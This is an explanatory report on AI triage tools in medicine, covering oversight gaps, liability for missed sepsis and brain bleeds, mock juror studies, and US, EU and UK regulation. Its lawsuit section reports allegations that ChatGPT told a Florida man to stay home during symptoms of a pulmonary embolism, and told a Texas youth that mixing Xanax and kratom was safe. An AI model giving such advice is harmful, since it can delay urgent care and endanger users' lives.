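When a clinician corrects the AI's failure to detect a bleed, she protects later patients only if she also reports the miss. The safety team might then notice that several missed bleeds came from the same scanner. In the framework's example, the clinical lead can suspend the AI for the affected uses, inform the hospital's digital team and report the problem to the vendor.

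Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight works only if people can obtain, notice and interpret the relevant information, and have both the authority and a practical way to act. In the case of the missed bleed, the first two layers each have a gap. The radiologist can override the AI but learns of the error too late, and the safety team can suspend the AI but may never hear of the error. A maximum wait for unflagged scans would address the radiologist's delay, and a random audit would address the safety team's lack of information.

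The researchers also completed their template for hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. The hiring example showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which suggests that the template can expose weaknesses in a written example. The framework defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe, but the researchers did not test whether using the framework achieves that.

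## Who answers for a wrong triage decision?

A patient harmed by a wrong triage decision may have a claim against the clinician, the hospital or the software's developer. Courts have decided so few cases about medical AI that it is hard to predict how they would divide responsibility. In experiments, ordinary people often hold the clinician liable, and their verdicts depend on the software's output.

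### What each party controlled and knew

Suppose a 67-year-old man comes to a crowded emergency department with a fever, a fast pulse and mild confusion. He has sepsis. The triage tool recommends level 4, and the nurse, who has 12 other people waiting, accepts it. The physician on duty sees only a list with the patient's name near the bottom. Three hours later, the patient collapses in the waiting room.

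| | Controlled | Knew | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The level she recorded | How the man looked and what he said | How often the tool misses sepsis |
| Physician | Whom to see next | The levels on the list | That this level was wrong |
| Hospital | The choice of tool, its threshold, training and staffing | How busy the department was | What happened at the triage desk |
| Developer | The design, the training data and the warnings to users | Test results from other hospitals | Anything about this man |

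The nurse could have raised the patient's triage level, but she didn't know how often the tool missed urgent cases, and the developer, who had those figures, didn't know about the patient. In this accountability gap, many people contributed to the error, but none had both the knowledge and the control to prevent it. The hospital comes closest to having both, because it chose the tool and the number of nurses and could have tested the tool on its own patients.

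Doctors in particular worry about their own liability. In the Axios article *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), legal and medical experts point to triage errors in which software misjudges how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing.

### Routes to legal responsibility

The rules differ between countries, but most claims would follow one of a few routes.

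**Professional negligence.** The patient must show that a clinician gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and that this caused the harm. According to a Yale radiologist whose analysis Health Imaging summarises, the law treats software that only supports a radiologist's decision as her instrument, not as a colleague. If courts take the same view of triage, the nurse can't defend herself simply by saying she followed the software. A court would ask whether a competent nurse, just as busy and with the same information, would have accepted level 4 for a feverish, confused man.

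A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, which lawyers call vicarious liability. It can also be negligent itself, even if the triage nurse did nothing wrong, for example by skipping local testing of the AI tool, setting a threshold that misses too many patients or ignoring earlier reports of missed sepsis.

**Product liability.** Under strict liability, the patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A single miss doesn't prove a defect. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% misses one urgent patient in ten even when it works as designed, and the developer may have told the hospital this. The man's claim would be stronger if the tool had performed worse than advertised, or had treated a missing temperature as a normal one.

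An AI tool's licence can leave all final decisions to clinicians, or require the hospital to cover the developer's legal costs. These terms mostly determine which company pays, but they can also affect whether a claim succeeds. In 2023, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful death case because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, Bettelheim reports.

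Whichever route he takes, the patient must also show that the error caused the harm, which can be the hardest part in sepsis cases. Civil courts in many countries ask whether the error more likely than not caused the outcome. Suppose the man dies after a three-hour delay, and that such a delay raises deaths among patients like him from 15 to 25 in every 100. The delay then accounts for 10 of the 25 deaths, or 40%, so his family would fail this test even though the delay was clearly dangerous. If the delay raised deaths to 35 in every 100, it would account for 20 of the 35, or 57%, and the family could succeed. Some courts instead compensate people for a lost chance of survival.

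### If the nurse overrode the tool, or the tool acted alone

If the tool had recommended level 2 and the nurse had chosen level 4, the claim would centre on her decision and on the hospital as her employer. The developer would have a strong defence, because following the tool's advice would have avoided the delay.

The hospital's conduct could still matter. If nine in ten of the tool's urgent recommendations were false alarms, and managers knew that nurses had stopped paying attention to them, a competent nurse in that department might well have dismissed this one too. The nurse's reason for dismissing it also matters. If she noted that the man's pulse had settled and that his wife described the confusion as normal for him, a court could assess her reasoning. Without a note, the court would see only that she had rejected a correct warning.

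The position is different if the man fills in his general practice's online form and the software books him an appointment for next week. No clinician has made a decision about him, so there may be no individual whose care a court can compare with a competent colleague's. A court would look instead at the practice, which chose to let the software act without review, and at the developer. A licence term that leaves final decisions to clinicians would be much less convincing if the practice and the developer both knew that no clinician would see the case.

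In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. When an organisation requires staff to use a particular product, the AMA wants hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance.

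The AMA has a fair point about compulsory tools, since a physician who must use one and can't check its inputs has little control over it. But the AMA is also seeking protection for its own members. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform.

### Does blame fall on the nearest person?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the human operator often takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

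One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Early news reports still blamed human error, and one mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

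The triage nurse is in a similar position. Her name is on the record, and everyone can see that she could have chosen another level. The threshold, the staffing and the developer's choice of training data are much less visible. Elish argues that an inquiry that examines only the operators' mistakes will leave the other causes in place, but she doesn't claim that operators are blameless. The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and the nurse accepted level 4 for a confused man with a fever.

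Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote in 2025 that, with medical AI, responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator". They noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

A nurse may face a disciplinary hearing over a wrong triage decision while her hospital or its insurer pays the compensation. There are also signs that courts look beyond the person using the AI. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that US courts are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does, and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

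The opposing view is that existing duties are enough if everyone's role is clear before anything goes wrong. Nurses must already assess patients competently, hospitals must provide safe systems, and manufacturers must sell safe products. On this view, the gap in accountability arises because nobody has decided who will test the tool, who can change its threshold and who must act on a report of a missed patient.

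Several sources support assigning roles. The AMA sets out distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations in a brief reported by Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The Conversation's *AI in the Emergency Department* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop means little until someone specifies "which human, in which loop, and with what authority". But the AMA doesn't think existing law is sufficient, since it is lobbying for new laws.

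Assigning roles can close much of the gap, but only if people have the means to carry out their duties. A policy stating that "the triage nurse remains responsible for the final level" assigns a role clearly. But if she has three minutes per patient and no information about what the tool misses, the policy also leaves her to take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. A better policy would make a named manager responsible for testing the tool for missed sepsis and give that person the power to turn it off.

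Radiologists are divided over legal responsibility for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers have used invented cases to study how jurors might react to AI. In a study published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues described two lawsuits to more than 1,300 members of the public. One involved a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the other a radiologist who missed signs of lung cancer. Participants read one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants were told the AI's error rate. The table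 gives the brain bleed results reported in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and by Bettelheim.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and its error rate was given | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

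Disagreeing with a correct AI was worse for the radiologist than having no AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave little or no protection by itself. With at most about 270 people per version, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance.

The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI calls normal that contain the abnormality. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and have more sympathy for radiologists once they learn that it isn't. Alternatively, if the AI is rarely wrong about scans it calls normal, jurors may conclude that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. Participants who knew how often the AI was wrong were also less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

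Jurors in a triage case might react very differently depending on which error rate they hear. In the earlier example of 10,000 emergency visits, the system missed 20 critically ill patients. They made up 10% of all critically ill patients, but only 0.24% of the 8,350 patients the system left unmarked (the false omission rate).

A later experiment tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan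 only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after the warning. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

In this scenario, reading the scan twice made the radiologist look more careful but didn't change the diagnosis or help the patient. A nurse who records her own triage level before seeing the tool's might get similar credit, but the experiment did not test that.

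In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios about AI treatment advice. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged physicians more favourably when they accepted the AI's advice, according to *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*. The effect was strongest when the advice was standard care. Legal scholars had argued that following non-standard advice would instead increase a physician's liability.

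These results suggest that jurors in the septic patient's case would judge a nurse more harshly for overriding a correct tool than for accepting a wrong recommendation. This is an extrapolation, because the participants judged physicians, not triage nurses. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and deliberate together before they decide.

All the participants knew that the patient had come to harm, and knowing this can make a missed finding seem obvious. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes a radiologist who observed that it is hard to persuade jurors that an expert could reasonably have missed an abnormality they can see once someone points it out. This hindsight bias would affect real trials too.

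The experiments also reveal an incentive to defer to AI warnings. A clinician who wrongly overrules a warning may face a lawsuit, while one who accepts a false alarm usually faces only extra work. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Triage nurses who feared this could accept every recommendation to raise a patient's urgency level, leaving truly urgent patients to wait behind more false alarms.

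### Lawsuits filed in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent case about AI and urgency involves a chatbot. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. The following claims about what happened to him have not been proved.

Winters alleges that in 2025 he asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, the lawsuit claims the chatbot advised him to stay at home in a recliner and told him he would need eight to ten more episodes before his condition was serious. Shortly before he went to hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage caused by blood clots in the lungs, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and the chatbot allegedly said it was probably not dangerous.

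He accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective product design and practising medicine without a licence. He wants damages and an order that ChatGPT end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help (Reuters, *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition*, 2026). He also asks the court to pause ChatGPT Health until outsiders have audited its safety, although that product did not exist when he fell ill.

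OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Under its terms, use of the output is "at your sole risk". This defence is specific to consumer products, because a patient in a waiting room has not agreed to such terms with the maker of a triage tool. The court may also have to decide how much the advice contributed. According to the lawsuit, doctors linked the embolism to his lack of movement, so the alleged advice to stay in a recliner could be a cause of the embolism as well as a reason for the delay.

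Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health* describes other claims against the company. In May 2026 a Texas couple sued over their son's death from an overdose, alleging that ChatGPT had told him it was safe to combine Xanax with the supplement kratom. Families had filed seven complaints in November 2025 over suicides and psychiatric crises. These cases concern harmful advice more than triage. Press coverage of all these lawsuits reports allegations and responses, but no rulings on fault.

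None of the lawsuits above concerns a tool that hospital staff used for triage or diagnosis, and the Alabama ruling predates 2025. Court records may contain cases that the press has missed, and private settlements are rarely made public. Lawsuits also tend to come years after a technology is introduced. The first US lawsuit over an ultrasound scan came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, and the first over an MRI scan came four years after MRI was, according to figures in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

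### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed this from 9 December). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that which rules apply depends on when the product was placed on the market or put into service, not on when the claim is made. A triage tool that a hospital already uses will therefore usually stay under the older rules.

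The Directive treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product. The company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer and is strictly liable for defects, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Only individuals can bring claims, so a hospital can't use the Directive to recover its own losses. The Directive generally doesn't cover services, and the nurse's decision would still be judged under negligence law.

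A hospital could become a manufacturer itself. According to a European Parliament summary, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as the manufacturer. Retraining a tool on the hospital's own records might qualify as a substantial modification. Choosing a threshold from the developer's options seems less likely to, but courts will have to decide which changes qualify.

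For the septic patient, a claim against the developer might go as follows:

1. He presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as triage notes that record a fever and confusion next to a recommendation of level 4.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for patients with sepsis. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
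3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court can presume that the tool was defective.
4. If the developer does comply but the technology makes the defect or its role in the harm excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that too, provided the patient shows that it is likely.

The developer can rebut either presumption with evidence. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that it is still unclear whether a minor failure to disclose would trigger the presumption of a defect. The last step matters most for machine learning. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* identifies the opacity of AI decisions as a main obstacle to establishing what caused a clinical error.

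Developers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may limit this defence. A developer might argue that nobody could have known the tool missed sepsis in confused older patients. The patient could reply that comparing the tool's results by age would have revealed the problem.

Each member state must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and five countries had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft when Matheson wrote on 4 December. The delay affects patients because a directive generally gives them no claim against a private company until national law includes it.

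National rules will also differ in places. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumptions easier to obtain. German courts will be able to order third parties, as well as the defendant, to produce evidence, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. A patient suing the developer could therefore ask for the hospital's records. But if a third party refuses, the court doesn't presume a defect.

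The Directive doesn't cover every gap, and members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that strict product liability should also cover software and AI. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and its final report is due in late 2027, so UK law has not changed yet.

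### The records a claimant needs

Whichever law applies, someone has to reconstruct what happened at the triage desk, but the final triage level in the patient's record alone doesn't show whether the nurse chose it or accepted it from the tool.

| Record | What it could show about the septic patient |
|---|---|
| Software version and threshold | Whether this was the version the hospital had tested, and whether another threshold would have put him at level 2 |
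| Input, exactly as the tool received it | Whether his temperature and the word "confused" reached the tool |
| Output, as it appeared on the screen | Whether the nurse saw only "level 4" or also a warning about missing data |
| The nurse's own level, any override and her reason | Whether she reached level 4 herself or copied it |
| Time of each step | How long she had to decide, and when someone could have noticed that he was getting worse |
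| Earlier incidents and test results | Whether the hospital or the developer already knew of similar misses |

Running the case again later can't replace these records, because the developer may have updated the tool and an LLM can give a different answer to the same input. A hospital that uses an LLM should therefore also save the instructions given to the model and any documents it retrieved. In the Winters case, for example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, five months before Winters sued. His saved conversations could show what the chatbot told him, but testing how it would have answered other patients may require access that only OpenAI can give.

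Hospitals and developers also need to keep records long enough for patients to use them in a claim. Under the Directive, a person has three years to claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The general limit is ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. If a system deleted its logs after 90 days, many patients would not yet have spoken to a lawyer.

Detailed logs can help or harm any of the parties. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a false alarm that a radiologist rightly dismissed stays on file. In the septic case, a log might show that the nurse accepted level 4 after two seconds, which on its own would look careless. An investigator would also need the staffing rota and the waiting list from that hour to judge whether she had time to do anything else.

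## What must be shown before and during use?

The evidence a developer must provide depends largely on the product's stated purpose. In the United States, the maker of software that flags urgent scans must submit test results to the FDA before selling it. Software that recommends a triage level to a nurse probably falls under the same rules. A general chatbot can advise millions of people on whether to seek care, and if its maker doesn't present it as a medical product, the maker doesn't have to show a regulator its error rate first. The European Union and the United Kingdom also rely on the stated purpose, but they place more duties on the hospital.

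### Scan-flagging software in the United States

The FDA created a category for this software in February 2018 and later wrote it into federal regulations through a final order (FDA, 2020). The software is in class II, for devices of moderate risk, and must meet extra conditions called special controls.

The definition of this category, as reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, allows software to notify clinicians that a scan looks urgent, but not to mark a location on the image or remove a scan from the queue. Staff must still read every scan in the usual way. A program that closed normal-looking scans, or reduced the number of radiologists who read them, would need a different route to market.

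Manufacturers usually apply through a process known as 510(k), in which they show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The special controls, quoted in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, require them to report:

- how well the software performs as a triage tool, for example whether clinicians review the flagged scans sooner
- how accurate the underlying algorithm is
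- the statistical uncertainty of the results
- separate results for factors such as disease stage and type of scanner

These tests could reveal that a tool works on only one make of scanner. They are less likely to reveal longer waits, like those in the Hamburg simulation, for patients whose scans the tool doesn't flag, because a manufacturer could measure waits only for flagged scans. The manufacturer also doesn't have to show that patients recover more often.

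### Which decision support escapes the rules?

US law has excluded some decision support from the definition of a medical device since 2016. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software must meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
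3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

A tool that recommends a triage level from one set of vital signs could meet the first criterion, because the FDA doesn't normally count single measurements as a pattern. It would probably fail the fourth, because triage nurses seem to make critical, time-sensitive decisions. The FDA considers that professionals making such decisions are unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning, and that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

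The guidance lists several similar products as devices, including software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke and an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. It doesn't mention software that recommends an acuity level, so a developer could still argue that such software isn't a device. The guidance also isn't legally binding.

The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid device rules, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA now says it won't enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The new guidance gives examples but no test for deciding when only one option is appropriate.

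The FDA also stopped treating time-critical use as a reason to fail the third criterion, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. But emergency triage tools gained little, because time-critical use still counts against a product under the fourth criterion and software must meet all four. In one of the FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event may avoid device rules, but the same software predicting the risk over the next 24 hours remains a device.

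### Chatbots and the patient who reads the answer

This exclusion covers only tools for health professionals, so software that gives medical recommendations to patients can't use it. Consumer chatbots avoid the device rules because a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. OpenAI, for example, says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment. Nguyen (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns* that it might come under FDA regulation if it were.

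MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's oversight. The agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, which produces new text or images. So the advice "go to the emergency department now" could be regulated when it comes from a product sold as a symptom checker but not when it comes from a chatbot.

The FDA opened a debate about generative AI devices in August 2026 with a discussion paper. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, describes a possible framework that would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The scale of independence has four steps:

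- giving information, such as a risk score
- directing the user to act
- taking action under a professional's supervision
- taking action alone

A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care would be on the second step. Firm advice to stay at home should be there for the same reason, and it is the more dangerous error if the patient is seriously ill.

According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also questions whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice any less directive, and considers assessing risk over a realistic conversation instead of a single answer. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* says developers might have to show that a product recognises urgent situations and explains its uncertainty. Depending on the risk, they could run it silently, have clinicians review its answers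 or conduct a clinical study.

The FDA is still only discussing these ideas, and says its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments on the paper. Even if the FDA adopted every idea, the rules would not cover a chatbot that doesn't count as a device.

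### Discrimination and the clinician's decision

US hospitals have their own duties, whether or not a tool is a medical device. A federal rule forbids health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". According to AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

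The rule is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, and they do not include the section on decision tools.

A triage recommender that uses age and sex clearly falls under these duties. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the definition covers tools that assess health or recommend care, but not tools for scheduling and staffing. The duty to identify tools might not cover one that uses insurance status or earlier emergency visits, which can be proxies for race, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

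The rule doesn't specify which steps a hospital must take to find these risks, according to a letter from the US health department (HHS). A hospital could read the developer's test results and still not know whether the tool misses more emergencies in one group than in another. Since a single hospital department could need years of data to find out, reasonable efforts may have to include sharing data with other hospitals.

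Some states also require a professional to review AI output. Since September 2025, Texas has let practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis only if they review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care. An Arizona law in effect since July 2026 covers insurance payment rather than how urgently patients need care. It requires a medical director to review denials that an insurer bases on medical necessity.

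None of these laws sets a maximum error rate or a minimum review time. They require a clinician to be involved, but a clinician who sees the AI's answer first may repeat its mistakes. Congress could also override such laws. In March 2026 the White House urged it to pre-empt state AI regulation broadly, according to National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026).

### The European Union's two routes to "high-risk"

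The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. An AI system can count as high-risk because its use is on a list in the Act, or because it is part of a product that already needs an independent safety assessment. The list includes systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching ambulances and other emergency services, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The EU has postponed these duties, and the new date depends on which of the two reasons makes a system high-risk.

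| Product | Why it is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department triage recommender | Named in the Act's list | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency call classifier | Named in the Act's list | 2 December 2027 |
| Scan-flagging tool | Medical device that needs independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| General chatbot with no stated medical purpose | Usually not high-risk | Neither date |

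A triage recommender will often also be a medical device, so it could qualify by both routes. Its developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. Tools already on the market before the duties apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life. For the triage recommender, that would mean identifying and reducing foreseeable failures, such as missed sepsis in a confused older man, and testing the tool against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The Act doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate.

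The system must also record events automatically, and the developer and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A patient has far longer than six months to bring a product liability claim.

The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The hospital must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties address many of the weaknesses that studies have found in human review, but not lack of time.

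The EU's 2017 medical device regulation already covers software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation, known as a notified body, must assess it. The AI Act lets developers combine its tests and documents with those required for the device. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties for high-risk systems would not apply to them directly.

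### The clinical safety case in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) uses two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each organisation must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a clinical safety case. A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the software is safe enough for its intended use.

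For the septic patient, the hospital's hazard log might contain an entry like this:

1. The hazard is that the tool gives a patient with sepsis a low priority.
2. Possible causes include a missing temperature and a threshold set too high.
3. The harm could be death, and staff estimate how likely it is.
4. Controls include a fixed rule for confused patients with a fever and a second check after an hour.
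5. The safety officer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

This process makes the hospital consider its own staffing and working habits, which testing the software alone would miss. But the likelihood in step 3 may be a guess, and the standards don't require a trial or a silent run to check it. No regulator has to approve the safety case before the tool is used, so its quality depends heavily on the people who write it.

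Device regulation is a separate requirement. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices in Great Britain. The rules there still derive from older EU law and place much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers can declare their own compliance. The same triage tool might therefore need an independent assessment in France but not in England. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

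A general chatbot that patients use at home is largely outside both sets of requirements. The NHS standards apply to products that NHS organisations use, and whether device law applies depends on the maker's stated purpose for the product.

### Monitoring, incident reports and public error rates

| | Who must monitor | Who must report serious incidents | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
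| US medical device | Manufacturer | Manufacturer and hospital | Summary of tests before sale, and individual reports |
| US decision support outside device rules | Nobody under FDA rules | Nobody under FDA rules | No required error rate |
| EU medical device | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | No general right to error rates in use |
| EU high-risk AI, once the duties apply | Developer and hospital | Developer, after the hospital informs it | Declared accuracy of listed uses |
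| British medical device in the NHS in England | Manufacturer and NHS organisation | Manufacturer | No required error rate |
| US consumer chatbot | Nobody under FDA rules | Nobody under FDA rules | Whatever the company or researchers publish |

US manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The FDA's database lists scan-triage software as ineligible for summary reporting of malfunctions, so manufacturers must report each such malfunction individually.

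In the EU and Great Britain, medical device manufacturers usually have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. In the EU, manufacturers will still report most incidents through this system rather than a second one under the AI Act. Chatbot companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but they don't have to measure how often their models under-triage patients.

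Incident reports can't be turned into error rates, because they don't show how many patients the software assessed or how many misses went unnoticed. A manufacturer also might not consider a single miss a malfunction, since even a triage tool that works as designed misses some emergencies.

The EU will go furthest towards publishing accuracy. Developers of systems on the Act's list must register them in a public database and include the instructions for use, which must state the level of accuracy. Patients may be able to look up a triage recommender's declared accuracy there, but the figure will come from the developer's tests, not from their hospital.

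### Lighter or stricter rules?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules could slow patients' access to beneficial tools, discourage investment and hand leadership in medical AI to other countries. It accepts that a framework could be either too strict or too lax. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said it added conditions that the law didn't require.

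Delaying a tool that works can harm patients. If TriageGO caused the improvement seen in the three departments that used it, a similar department with 1,000 critically ill patients a year would miss about 43 more of them for every year it had to wait for the tool.

Repeated reviews also cost money. In October 2025 a radiology AI company asked the FDA to exempt some manufacturers from 510(k) review for several kinds of imaging software, including scan triage, in return for added special controls. The ACR, which represents American radiologists, suggested in its comments on the petition that accreditation could provide safeguards beyond those aimed at the manufacturer or the device.

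Uncertainty about the rules can hold companies back as much as strict rules can. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many developers are focusing on administrative tools until the FDA clarifies its requirements, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Sharif Vakili, who runs a company that uses AI to follow up with patients between visits, wants the FDA to lead, since the alternatives are a patchwork of rules or a rushed response to bad actors.

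One argument for stricter rules is that some products, such as Epic's first sepsis model, came into wide use before anyone outside the company had tested them properly. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. She regards commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

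The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch and rely more on monitoring afterwards. A pilot scheme called TEMPO already lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. This approach could bring good tools to patients sooner, and it suits products that change too often for a single test to establish their safety.

Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates. But a company that waits for complaints won't hear from most patients whom its triage software wrongly told to stay at home. A developer allowed to launch with less evidence should therefore have to audit a random sample of low-priority patients and publish the miss rate.
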